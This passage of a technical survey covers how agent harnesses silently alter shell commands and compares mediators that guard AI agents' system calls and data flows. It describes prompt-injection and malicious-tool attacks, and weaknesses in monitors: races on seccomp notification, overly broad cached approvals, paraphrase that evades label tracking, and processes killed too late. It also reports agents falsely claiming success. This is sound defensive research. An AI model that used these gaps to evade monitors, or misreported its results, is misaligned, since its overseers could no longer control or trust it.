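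The next step is to check whether the received text still describes the same action. Comparing the strings gives too many false alarms. In Bash, merging the two backslashes in `"a\\b"` leaves the word unchanged, but merging them in `'a\\b'` produces a different word and so changes the action. The protocol therefore parses the written and received texts by the receiver's rules and compares the results. For Bash, it compares the operators, the words and any blocks of input text, and for a program, it compares the arguments.

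Two people independently judged pairs of sent and received texts and agreed on 115 of them. The protocol gave the same answer as they did on all 115, while string comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs in which both texts had the same effect.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the protocol finds the right hop by injecting known faults into a path that had delivered every test value correctly. Of 168 injections, 30 changed what the program received. The protocol identified the correct hop in all 30 cases and reported no divergence in the other 138.

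### How often real calls change

The main data are 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and Codex on Windows over 11 weeks. Yang and colleagues replayed the calls through witnesses, concentrating on *exposed* calls, whose text has features that a hop might change. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a block of input text or a pair of backslashes, or has at least 1,000 characters. Most exposed calls carry code, escape sequences or long text.

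Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of the 7,491 exposed calls, or 12.0%. It changed no other Bash calls, so it changed about 2.8% of all 32,259. It changed 67% of the calls with a pair of backslashes and every call of at least 8,000 characters.

Of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) executed the wrong action without reporting an error. All 11 calls that ran after being cut short failed with an error. On the PowerShell tools, 297 of 4,491 exposed calls (6.6%) changed, usually because a value lost a quotation mark.

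These rates may not apply elsewhere. In Windows sessions from two developers outside the company, only 7 of 657 exposed calls (about 1%) changed. The rate depends heavily on how often an agent writes backslashes and long commands. The replay undercounts changes in the sessions it covers, though, because it used the shortest wrapper that each harness generates, and some real sessions had longer wrappers that cut more commands.

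Linux was much safer when the harness passed the command to Bash as a single argument, which is the usual arrangement. All 161,214 calls from the outside developers' Codex sessions arrived unchanged this way. The changes occurred in harnesses that handled the text in some other way before Bash parsed it. For example, Terminus-2, an agent used on the Terminal-Bench benchmark, types commands into an interactive Bash session, which treats a tab as a request to complete a word. Each of the ten harnesses in the study changed some calls on at least one of the two systems.

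Bug reports also suggest that command execution is a weak point, though they cover far more than altered calls. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined over 3,800 public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that 25% affected command execution.

### One change can hide another

Some harnesses, such as Aider, start PowerShell by appending the agent's command to PowerShell's own command line. PowerShell's start-up code parses that line first and removes the double quotation marks, so in the Node example the command becomes `node -e 'console.log(test)'`. The process interface then has no inner quotation marks to remove, so it appears to work correctly. If someone repairs the wrapper, the quotation marks survive until hop 4 and disappear there.

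Yang and colleagues measured this with IEC-Bench, a benchmark they built from kinds of change they had seen in real use. It includes 67 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair need the same tool calls and differ in one piece of text and the data built from it. In one task, the text triggers a change on some launches. A pair is *lost* if the agent passes the harmless version and fails the other.

To find out which lost pairs the path had caused, they replayed the agent's recorded actions with particular hops repaired. On the launch that appends the command, repairing both hops rescued 69 lost pairs. Repairing only the wrapper rescued 31, and repairing only the process interface rescued none, because the quotation marks had already been lost. The process interface's effect on the other 38 pairs (55.1%) could therefore be seen only after the wrapper was repaired. A developer who fixes one hop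 and sees some tests recover can easily conclude that the model caused the remaining failures.

### Repairing the path or refusing the call

Adding more quotation marks or escape characters may not repair the call, because the next parser may remove those too. INTACT, the repair system that Yang and colleagues built, instead tries to send the call through a channel that the faulty hop does not parse. In Claude Code, it writes the command to a file and gives Bash a short instruction to run that file. The file runs in the same shell process, so the working directory, variables and exit status are the same as if Bash had run the command directly. For the launch that appends the command, INTACT encodes the whole command in letters and digits, so PowerShell's start-up code has no quotation marks to remove.

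PowerShell 5.1 has no such channel at the process interface, so INTACT escapes the argument according to the receiving program's rules, as `console.log(\"test\")`, and Node's start-up code turns each `\"` back into a quotation mark. INTACT refuses any call that no method can deliver unchanged, including every multi-line command under `cmd.exe`, and reports to the agent which hop caused the problem.

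In the replay of IEC-Bench, 173 lost pairs contained a changed call, and 137 of them (79.2%) passed after the repair. None of the 187 lost pairs without a changed call passed, which is good evidence that INTACT corrects the path and does not otherwise help the agent. Of the 36 pairs that still failed, 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed. In another 12, the agent had given up after a misleading error, so the recording contained no further actions. The last two used constructs that INTACT can't deliver.

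INTACT also helped agents that were running live. On the launch that appends the command, three open models together passed 127 of 201 test items with INTACT and 26 without it. In the company's sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed, and added a median of 4 milliseconds per call.

The repair works only if someone has measured the launch beforehand. INTACT doesn't check every call for new kinds of damage, so an update to the harness or shell could introduce a change that nobody notices until someone measures again. If the program itself misreads an argument that arrived unchanged, INTACT can only refuse the call. The benchmark contains the kinds of change that its authors had already observed, so the recovery rate is probably higher than it would be on unfamiliar ones.

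### The same replies with one more parser

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a single extra parser. The benchmark has 56 tasks, such as writing exact text to a file, and the model answers each with one Bash command. The test checks the final state of the files or other data, so any command that produces the right result passes.

Each reply was run directly and then again inside `bash -c "..."`, without escaping, so that an outer Bash processed the text before an inner one ran it. For example, when the correct command `echo 'costs $5'` is wrapped this way, its single quotation marks are inside double ones, so the outer Bash ignores them and replaces `$5` with an empty value. The command then prints "costs" and reports success.

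For eight model configurations, the extra parser lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. The replies were identical, so the models cannot have caused the difference. Sending the commands through a real remote connection on the same machine produced the same losses to within one task. Escaping the replies properly, or running them from a temporary file, removed the loss.

An ordinary benchmark score can hide this effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed 94.6% of the tasks when its replies ran directly, and 30.4% when the same replies went through the extra parser. After being told about the parser, it wrote different commands and passed 91.1% with the parser in place. The 94.6% and 91.1% scores are close because the model changed its commands. The new commands passed only 55.4% of the tasks when they ran directly, so a model that adapts to one path can do badly on another.

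Six of the eight configurations recovered at least 30 points when given information about the parser, and the other two recovered nothing. Yang and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they gave three older open models a description of the path. On one PowerShell launch, the number of test items passed fell from 104 to 85 out of 201. One model had started joining its commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 rejects. Relying on the model to compensate is therefore risky, and a harness that controls the launch doesn't need to.

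Shangao Li and colleagues added the faulty parser on purpose, so *QuoteBench* doesn't estimate how common such failures are. Its temporary-file repair also bypasses only the wrapper. Yang and colleagues used that repair to diagnose 137 failures that the path had caused, and it detected 51. It detected all 20 failures on Claude Code's Bash launch, where the wrapper was at fault, but none of the 48 caused only by the process interface.

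### What an approval covers

A mediator that reads the model's output before it reaches the host wrapper approves only *a*, the action the model wrote. If a later hop changes the call, the approval doesn't apply to what ran, however carefully the mediator or the user examined the text.

Inspecting the agent's command more closely won't show whether the program will receive it as written. Shangao Li and colleagues ran ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, on commands that failed only because of an extra parser. It flagged 34.6% of them. Most of the commands were well formed, and the fault arose after the agent wrote them.

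A mediator can either control the launch and make sure each hop preserves the approved action, or intercept the call later and check the arguments the program is about to receive. The second option also requires a copy of the original call, since altered arguments may look ordinary. In either case, the mediator should refuse the call if it finds a mismatch.

A repair like INTACT also has to work with the approval step. Once it has moved a command into a file, the text sent to Bash is only an instruction to run that file and doesn't describe what the command does. Yang and colleagues therefore still apply the harness's permission rules to the original call. The mediator must also prevent changes to the file between approval and execution, as with the approved scripts in Jing's tests.

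### Logs that blame the model

An agent's log usually contains each call and its result, but not what each hop in between received, so when a call is changed on the way and fails, it looks as though the model wrote a bad command. In the company's sessions, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error. The protocol attributed 306 of them to the path, 84 to the model, and 36 to another interpreter that the command itself had started.

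The agents were misled too. They recovered from 162 of the 306 failures by retrying, but each call that eventually succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as a request with no failures. Retrying never fixed the other 144. In a separate test, 13 models each tried three times to save a change in Git with a message containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only one of the 39 runs recorded the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent claiming success.

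People who investigate failures often use a language model to identify the cause from the log. Yang and colleagues tested this on 102 failures for which two human annotators had agreed on the cause, 56 of which were caused by the path. A judge given the whole log at once attributed 97 failures to the agent's model and none to the path. The protocol correctly identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path. The judge ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. A newer one might recognise some familiar patterns, but its answer would still be a guess because the log doesn't contain the evidence.

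Logs can list actions that never happened. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a benchmark whose harness ran only the first of several tool calls in a reply but stored the whole reply. The model later read the stored text as a record of calls that had run. Aggarwal and colleagues found another harness that silently dropped every call after the first. An investigator reconstructing an incident from such a log would count effects that did not occur.

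The remedy is to record what the harness does as well as what the model writes. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that logs the arguments, return values and errors of selected functions inside the harness. Shared identifiers link these entries to the agent's log, so a developer can follow one request through the harness. The monitor covers only the steps inside the harness, so the developer would still need a record made at the process interface to find out what PowerShell passed to Node.

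## Catching effects that the request does not mention

A mediator can parse `python -m pytest tests/orders` correctly, make sure that Python receives exactly those arguments, and still miss the most important effect, because the test files determine what Python does.

A tool can also do things that its description omits. In one of the attacks that Joos and Pradel used to test AgentBouncer, the agent has a tool called `validate_patch`, which is described as checking whether a patch (a file that lists changes to code) is well formed. The tool does this, and then deletes `/etc/gshadow`, where Linux keeps the passwords of user groups. The call and the reply are the same as those of a tool that only checks the patch, so a mediator with no other information has to either allow the deletion or block harmless tools as well.

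To find effects that the request does not mention, a mediator can analyse the tool's code in advance or wait until the running program calls the kernel to carry out the operation. AgentBouncer waits for the kernel call.

### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer uses seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a program's system calls. When a tool makes a call that concerns files, program execution, the network or other processes, the kernel pauses the call and notifies AgentBouncer, an ordinary program that runs outside the agent's container. If AgentBouncer denies the call, the kernel never carries it out, and the tool gets a permission error, which many programs can handle.

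Tools make far too many system calls for a language model to judge each one. AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task in runs without an attack. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending them all to a model would take about 25 hours and cost about USD 13 per task. AgentBouncer therefore looks for an answer in three other places first:

1. The *exact cache* holds the model's earlier decisions on identical requests in the same task.
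2. The *preset profile* has 60 records that allow common operations, such as running the system's own programs, reading shared libraries and stopping processes that the tool itself started.
3. The *promotion cache* lists folders and web addresses for which the model has approved everything underneath.

The profile can also contain denials, which override its allow records, but the default version has none. Joos and Pradel left out denials for well-known attack targets so that the results would not depend on rules fitted to their own test attacks.

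If none of the three covers a request, the model decides. It receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request itself. AgentBouncer withholds the output of earlier tools because an attacker could hide instructions there. The model assesses whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It must refuse anything unsafe, however necessary it seems. It must allow anything clearly safe, even if its purpose is not yet clear, so that an agent can explore, for example by writing a scratch file before anyone can tell whether the idea will help. For anything else, the less necessary the operation looks, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

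### One file write from start to finish

In the web-shop example, the user wants the order form fixed, and one of the tests writes a temporary file. AgentBouncer handles the write as follows:

1. Before the tool starts, the harness sends AgentBouncer the tool call and the text in which the agent explained it.
2. Python asks the kernel to open `/tmp/pytest-of-ana/pytest-0/order.json` for writing. The kernel pauses the call, and AgentBouncer turns it into a triple of operation, resource and access mode.
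3. AgentBouncer finds no earlier decision on this request, no record for it in the profile and no approved folder above it.
4. The model receives the request. Writing scratch data during a test run is safe and fits the task, so the model allows it and gives a one-sentence reason for the log.
5. The model also decides that everything under `/tmp/pytest-of-ana/pytest-0/` is equally safe to write, and AgentBouncer adds this folder to the promotion cache.
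6. The kernel opens the file, and the test continues.

When the test writes a second file in the same folder, AgentBouncer uses the promotion cache to allow it. If Python opens `order.json` for writing again, AgentBouncer uses the decision stored in the exact cache. It doesn't reuse either cache for another task, because that task might need different permissions.

Few requests therefore reach the model. In runs without an attack, the profile settled 96.69% of requests and the caches settled another 3.28%, which left an average of 7.8 requests per task for the model.

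AgentBouncer checks the test's download of exchange rates slightly differently. It lets programs connect only to the machine itself or to its own decrypting proxy, which submits each web request to the same procedure. In one of Joos and Pradel's attacks, a script read a configuration file and sent the contents to an outside server. The model allowed the script to read the file in three of the attack's four versions, which is reasonable because many programs read such files. In all four, it blocked the script from sending the contents.

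When the tool finishes, AgentBouncer adds a list of the model's refusals to the tool's output. The agent can then tell why something failed, and may notice that the tool tried to do something unrelated to its job.

### Testing with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel took 85 attack goals from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code. The goals fall into 17 categories, such as changing system files, stealing data and giving an outsider control of the machine. The researchers dropped eight of the benchmark's original categories because they could not turn them into real attacks on a computer. They paired each goal with an ordinary task from SWE-bench Verified and delivered it by four routes:

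- An instruction in the task description tells the agent to run a harmful command as a set-up step.
- A tool does its advertised job and also carries out the attack.
- A harmful script is already on the machine, and the task description calls it a mandatory check.
- The project contains code that carries out the attack when the agent runs the tests or imports the project.

Both the agent and AgentBouncer's judge used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Without a defence, 99.41% of the 340 attacks succeeded, compared with 10.59% (36 attacks) with AgentBouncer.

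In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. The difference is little more than one task in 85, so it doesn't show that AgentBouncer helps, but there is also no sign of harm. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one operation in 3.42% of ordinary tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. Many of the wrongful refusals involved `/etc/passwd`, a file that programs use to look up user names. If `ls` cannot read this file, it prints user numbers instead of names but otherwise works normally.

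AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and USD 0.0036 to each task. The expense is negligible, but the delay is a 79% increase on tasks that otherwise took about a minute. A user waiting for the result would notice that delay, though it could be acceptable when the agent works unattended.

Joos and Pradel also tried refusing every request that the preset profile and caches did not cover, without consulting a model. This stopped every attack in the set, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. It could not write to the project, and its few successes came from submitting a patch without editing the files. Consulting the model makes the agent usable but lets some attacks through.

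### Defences that see less or react later

The comparison with other defences shows how much the choice of information matters. The column for malicious tools most directly tests whether a defence catches effects that the request does not mention.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Malicious-tool attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Ordinary tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
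| None | 99.41% | 100% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules for tool calls) | 28.82% | 89.41% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard 4 on the initial prompt | 84.12% | 100% | 75.29% | – |
| Llama Guard 4 on each tool call | 11.47% | 12.94% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift (compares tool calls with a plan) | 83.53% | 100% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel (monitors system events) | 33.82% | 50.59% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
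| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 7.06% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's safety model, came close to AgentBouncer's overall attack rate when it judged each tool call, but only by refusing most calls, and the agent solved one task in 85. Drift rarely interfered with ordinary work, but it stopped none of the attacks that came by the three routes other than the injected command. When the task description told the agent to run a planted script, Drift included running the script in its plan.

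One of AgentSpec's rules blocks any use of Python. This rule accounts for much of AgentSpec's success against planted scripts, and also for many of the ordinary calls it blocked. Joos and Pradel had to translate the rules from Python to shell commands, and they also adapted Drift, so the figures may not show how these systems perform in the settings their developers built them for.

AgentSentinel observes what programs do, but only after they have done it. If a model then classifies the event as unsafe, AgentSentinel kills the process. In the `validate_patch` attack, the model correctly identified deleting the file as harmful, but the file was already gone. In 24 attacks, the full effect happened before AgentSentinel killed the process, and in another 37, part of the effect did.

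But lateness explains only about a fifth of AgentSentinel's 115 failures. AgentSentinel also lacked information. It does not receive the URL or content of a network request, and in 32 of 100 network attacks its model classified the connection to the attacker as safe. AgentBouncer's model made that mistake twice. AgentSentinel also has no event for a program that kills another process, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded. With the same descriptions, AgentSentinel would still have missed many of these attacks even if it had stopped operations before they ran.

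AgentSentinel also added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost as AgentBouncer. All these results come from tests that a competing system's developers ran, using attacks they assembled.

### What the remaining attacks had in common

AgentBouncer stopped every attack in 11 of the 17 categories. Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded consisted of a step that is not clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The model was more likely to accept such steps when the task description gave a reason for them. Attacks through the two routes that put text in the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the other two routes.

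Attacks that add malicious code to `~/.bashrc` succeeded in 5 of 20 cases because AgentBouncer's description of a file write does not include the content. Adding a folder to the search path and adding an attacker's command produce the same request, so a stricter judge would refuse both more often. Joos and Pradel suggest also giving the model the content. This should help, but it would expose the model to text that an attacker may have written.

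Decisions stored in AgentBouncer's caches caused two of the failures. In one, the model let a search program read a file under `/sys`, where Linux exposes information about the system, and approved reading the whole folder. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without another check. The setting was not very sensitive, but the approval was much broader than the operation that prompted it.

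AgentBouncer cannot catch some effects because they happen too late. For example, code that the agent writes today may run tomorrow on a build server, and writing it may look like ordinary work.

### Changing a request while it waits

AgentBouncer pauses a system call before the kernel acts, but the kernel may still act on something other than what AgentBouncer checked. To open a file, a program gives the kernel the memory address where the file's name is stored. A mediator reads the name from that address, and if it tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the name again. A program can have several *threads*, which run at the same time and share memory, so while one thread waits for the verdict, another can change the name.

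For this reason, Arch Linux's *seccomp unotify.2*, a copy of the Linux manual page on passing system calls to another program, describes the mechanism as "explicitly not intended" for implementing security policy. Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added this warning to the page's source, *seccomp_unotify.2*, in response to a report by Jann Horn of Google.

AgentBouncer uses this mechanism for security policy, and its threat model includes malicious tools and scripts, which could be multithreaded. AgentBouncer's model takes 3.3 seconds on average to decide, which gives another thread plenty of time to act.

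The danger depends on how AgentBouncer completes an approved call. A mediator can open the file and hand the open file to the program, so the kernel never reads the name a second time. Joos and Pradel write only that allowed calls proceed as usual, which suggests that the kernel simply continues the original call. They do require Linux 5.14, the version that introduced a way to hand over a file and complete the call in one step, but this is only weak evidence that AgentBouncer uses that method. They don't discuss the race or report a test of it, so the 10.59% doesn't measure how AgentBouncer performs against an attacker who tries to exploit it.

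The problem is old. *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes five kinds of problem that Tal Garfinkel and his colleagues had while building a sandbox that intercepted system calls: races, copying the operating system's logic incorrectly, overlooking indirect routes to a resource, allowing an unsafe subset of a complicated interface, and causing side effects by refusing calls.

Joos and Pradel do not address Garfinkel's account, but the low rate of failed tool calls in their data suggests that refusals seldom disrupt ordinary programs. It does not rule out subtler side effects, such as a program ignoring an error and continuing with incomplete data. AgentSentinel has no event for killed processes, which is an example of an overlooked route. AgentBouncer does intercept process management, but the experiment does not establish that it intercepts every route to every resource. AgentBouncer must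 also determine which file a path refers to, following any symbolic links, before it can apply its records. The paper does not explain how it does this, so readers cannot tell whether it always identifies the same file as the kernel.

Joos and Pradel do discuss a slower version of the race, in which an attacker rewrites a script after the model has approved running it. AgentBouncer will then allow the new version from its cache. They reply that the script still needs approval before it deletes a file or contacts a server, which is a good answer as long as no earlier approval covers those operations too.

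### Rules inside the kernel

A mediator can avoid the race over arguments by checking the operation inside the kernel, after the kernel has copied the arguments and found the file. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs in the kernel. These programs cannot wait for a language model, so someone has to write the rules in advance.

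Developers have already written many such rules in ordinary English, in the instruction files that coding agents read. Zheng and colleagues examined the files of 64 popular projects and found 1,361 rules, of which ActPlane could in principle enforce 607. Most of the rules about a computer's operations depended on context, as "run the test suite" depends on which command runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues therefore have a language model read the project and translate each rule into ActPlane's own language. A rule to protect the web shop's accounts might look like this:

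```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule keep-accounts:
  block unlink "/home/ana/shop/accounts/**" if AGENT
  because "The accounts have no backup."
```

The first line labels the agent's process, and the label spreads to programs the agent starts and to files those programs write. The rule therefore covers calls to `unlink`, the system call that deletes a file, whether they come from the agent itself, a script or a test. The agent receives the explanation in the last line.

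A rule can `block` an operation before it happens, `kill` the process afterwards, or `notify` the agent without preventing anything. Zheng and colleagues say that blocking leaves no gap between check and use. This is plausible given where the check takes place, but they do not report having tested it. The claim does not extend to `kill`, which, like AgentSentinel, can act too late. When a model translated the 607 rules, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified, 29% blocked and 5% killed.

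Zheng and colleagues prepared 190 short agent sessions to test the rules, 114 of which broke a rule. Some violations were direct tool calls, while others happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the best-hidden violations.

The agent went on to comply in 86 of the 114 violating sessions. That number fell to 27 when ActPlane gave a generic refusal without the explanation, although it detected nearly as many violations. ActPlane also wrongly hindered 18 of the 76 permitted sessions when it gave explanations, compared with 1 when it did not. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad, but the version without explanations used the same engine, so the agents may also have abandoned permitted work after reading a mistaken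 objection. A language model judged all these outcomes, and people checked a sample.

In another test, a model wrote rules for ActPlane from the descriptions of 361 workplace tasks before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented this in 78 of them (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it. The misses included harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside a separate service, none of which its kernel checks could recognise.

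ActPlane slowed a replay of agent actions by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and a build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4% with 100 rules. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a violation. ActPlane is much faster than AgentBouncer because the reasoning is done beforehand, but it can stop only operations that its rules cover, whereas AgentBouncer's model can evaluate an unexpected operation when it occurs.

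### Limits derived from the tool call

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose setting new limits for each tool call. Their system first decides whether the call is acceptable, using fixed rules and, in doubtful cases, a language model. It then works out which files and network addresses the tool may use and gives this list to the kernel before the tool starts. The limits also apply to every program the tool starts. For `run_tests`, the list might include the project, the temporary folder and the exchange-rate server, so a planted test could not read the user's SSH keys.

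The permissions come from several sources, and AgentKernel grants only what all of them allow:

*S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx*

The three sets on the right are what the developer declared, what the operator granted and what the current context permits. If a mistake makes one set too broad, the tool still gets no more access than the other two allow.

The design connects a call's purpose to its effects without asking a model about each operation, but it needs a correct list before the tool runs. Joos and Pradel's experiment without a model shows the problem with a list that is too short, and a list long enough for any test suite might include what an attacker wants. Zou and colleagues expect tools to declare their needs, but a careless or dishonest declaration does not help if the other two sets are broad.

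Zou and colleagues state as a security property of AgentKernel that no process can make a system call outside the list. They are less definite about how this is enforced, describing a monitoring program that pauses a process when it breaks the limits. If the pause comes after the kernel has deleted a file, the property does not hold. They have not yet measured AgentKernel's speed or its resistance to attacks under realistic conditions, so its intended benefits remain design claims.

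### Analysing the tool's code

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, look for undisclosed effects before anyone calls the tool. Their example is a tool that writes text to a file. It also reports the length of the text to a statistics service, which its description does not mention. A program analyses the tool's code and produces a *synopsis* of its possible effects:

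```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The last line shows that something derived from the content can be sent over the network. If the user's policy forbids this for confidential code, the agent's software blocks the call.

The analysis has to cover every possible run, so it cannot determine whether a particular file path will be inside the user's project. A mediator that used only this analysis would have to reject the tool or allow it to write anywhere. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to replace the ordinary write function with a small wrapper that receives the limits for the current call and checks the actual path just before writing. A second analysis confirms that the developer used such wrappers wherever necessary and that no code changes the limits before they reach the wrapper.

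Their prototype handles tools written in Rust. They replayed three recorded sessions, once with only intended effects and once with an unwanted effect. Combining analysis with wrappers gave the right result in all six cases. Analysis alone blocked one session that had only intended effects, and a fixed sandbox around the whole tool server made three mistakes. These results show that the parts can work together, but six cases are too few to give a good estimate of error rates, and the experimenters supplied the policies.

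This approach could also cover tools on another company's server, which a mediator in the user's kernel cannot access. The user would need proof that the server is running the analyzed code. Adam and colleagues propose *remote attestation*, in which special hardware certifies which program is running, but their prototype does not include it.

The analysis also stops when a tool starts a shell command. The prototype runs such commands but keeps their file changes temporary and checks them at the end. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably than Rust, so a version for those languages would probably reject more legitimate calls.

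## Judging sequences of actions

A policy can forbid a result that no single operation produces. Suppose the web shop keeps its customers' names, addresses and unpaid orders in `customers.csv`, and its policy is that customer data must not leave the company. Ana asks an agent to add up the unpaid orders in euros. The agent has to read the file and fetch today's exchange rates from a website, and the shop permits both. But an injected instruction could make the agent read the file and then put its contents into a web request.

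### Two rules and one remembered bit

Written as two independent rules, the policy looks like this:

```
allow  read "customers.csv"
allow  web request
```

Together, the rules allow the data to leak. A Progent-style single-call rule could allow requests only to the exact address of the exchange-rate table, but then the agent couldn't look up anything else, even before reading the file. A web request could be harmful only after the agent has read the file, but a mediator that keeps no record of earlier calls has to treat requests before and after the read alike.

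The condition for a correct policy from the first section extends to histories. Write *h* for the operations that have already run, *m(h)* for what the mediator remembers of them, and *v(h, x)* for the verdict that *x* deserves after *h*. Some policy can be right every time exactly when the following holds for all histories *h* and *k* and all operations *x* and *y*:

*if m(h) = m(k) and d(x) = d(y), then v(h, x) = v(k, y).*

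Without memory, *m(h)* is the same for every history, so the condition fails as soon as one request deserves different verdicts before and after the read. Remembering one bit is enough to stop the leak:

```
at the start:                 seen = 0
on a read of customers.csv:   seen = 1
on a web request:             allow if seen = 0, otherwise refuse
```

If the file is the only source of customer data, and the mediator sees every read and every request, then no web request can carry the data out in any wording or encoding. (The mediator has to work below the tool call for this, since a script can read the file and send it in one call.)

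However, the mediator also blocks the exchange-rate request if the agent reads the file first. Ana's agent could fetch the rates before reading the file, but agents often don't know what to look up until they have read something. The bit also can't safely return to 0 while the file's contents are still in the model's context.

### Tracking where each value came from

A mediator can block fewer harmless requests by remembering something about each value instead of one bit about the whole session. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, attach a label to every value, consisting of a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C* (such as "credentials") and a flag *t* for whether the value comes from a trusted source. When an operation combines two values, the result gets the label

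*(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)*

so adding public text to a confidential report leaves it confidential, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The shop's policy then becomes a rule that only public values may go into a web request. The address of the exchange-rate table comes from Ana's request and is public, so the agent can fetch the rates even after reading the file. A request that contains a row of the file is confidential, and the mediator refuses it.

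Labels are easy to follow through ordinary tools, whose inputs and outputs are separate values, but not through a language model, which mixes what it has read. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, try to recover each value's origin by comparing text. Their mediator, Kairos, runs outside the agent's virtual machine, so it can inspect only what goes in and out. It treats an outgoing value as trusted if the value matches one from a trusted source, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. It treats a request as sensitive if the request contains any token from a sensitive source, such as a name or number.

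This method fails when the model paraphrases. If a line of the file reads `Ortiz, 900`, a request containing "Ortiz" matches, but "Mr O. is nine hundred behind" does not, though it reveals much the same information. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values, but a model that merely summarises a file also changes its wording. If Kairos fails to match a trusted value, it holds the request for review, but if it fails to match a sensitive one, it may release the data.

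Kairos's trust check partly makes up for this weakness because it covers the values that control an effect, such as the destination of a request. An injected instruction usually supplies its own address, which comes from an untrusted source, so Kairos holds the request whatever its wording. The paraphrase still gets through if it is sent to a destination the policy already trusts.

A mediator could avoid the guesswork by labelling everything the model writes with everything it has read so far. That would be sound, but it would bring back the problem of the single bit. Hempel and colleagues expect it to delay nearly every effect after the first untrusted read.

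In Agenra, the agent refers to stored values by *handles* instead of writing out their content. In its main example, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice. The `Sanitize` tool picks out those fields, and a rule requires the message body to be a result of `Sanitize`. The agent passes a handle, and the mediator looks up the stored value and its origin. Identical text from another source doesn't satisfy the rule. For Ana's task, the equivalent would be a tool that adds up the unpaid orders and returns only the total. The drawback is that the agent can't include a summary in its own words in the message.

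The rule about `Sanitize` also shows how easily a policy about origins can have a gap. The rule checks which tool produced the message but not what the tool received, so an attacker's text would satisfy it after passing through `Sanitize`. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues found that a second rule, which requires the tool's input to be the private report, rejects such messages and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps. Someone also has to vouch that `Sanitize` removes the secret from the text, since changing a label doesn't remove it.

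*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) tracks the whole ancestry of each value. Its mediator, ARM, records a graph of tool calls, their results and the fields within those results. It has five levels of trust, from tool descriptions at the bottom to the operator's instructions at the top, and a call is only as trusted as the least trusted item among its ancestors. Suppose an outsider's email asks for a transfer of money, and the agent passes the text through a formatting tool and sends the result to the finance department. A simpler check that only tests whether the text appeared in an earlier tool result would accept the message, but ARM traces the text back to the email and blocks the call. ARM can also treat the name in a contact record as trusted and the address as untrusted, if somebody has assigned different levels to the two fields.

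ARM's algorithm takes the list of data items behind each call as an input, so it does not solve the problem of paraphrase. Its levels also measure trust, so this check would allow a customer file from a trusted internal tool to be sent out.

### Patterns for a whole task

In Ana's case, the mediator hardly needs to track data at all if it knows which steps her task requires. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write a policy for each task as a pattern over sequences of tool calls. A pattern for Ana's request could be:

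```
read_file(path="customers.csv") || get_page(url="https://rates.example/latest")
```

The sign `||` means that both calls may happen, in either order. The agent can fetch the rates after reading the file, and because the address is fixed, it cannot contain customer data. A hijacked agent could still leak a little information through the order or timing of its calls, which Sapien is not designed to prevent.

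Other tasks depend on what the agent finds out along the way. If Ana asks for a refund to the person who sent her money last week, nobody knows the recipient in advance, but the pattern can bind the result of one call and use it to check the next:

```
list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_last_week))
```

Here the dot means "then", `@past` stores the list of transactions, and `paid_last_week` is a short Python function that searches that list for the recipient. A second function could check the amount.

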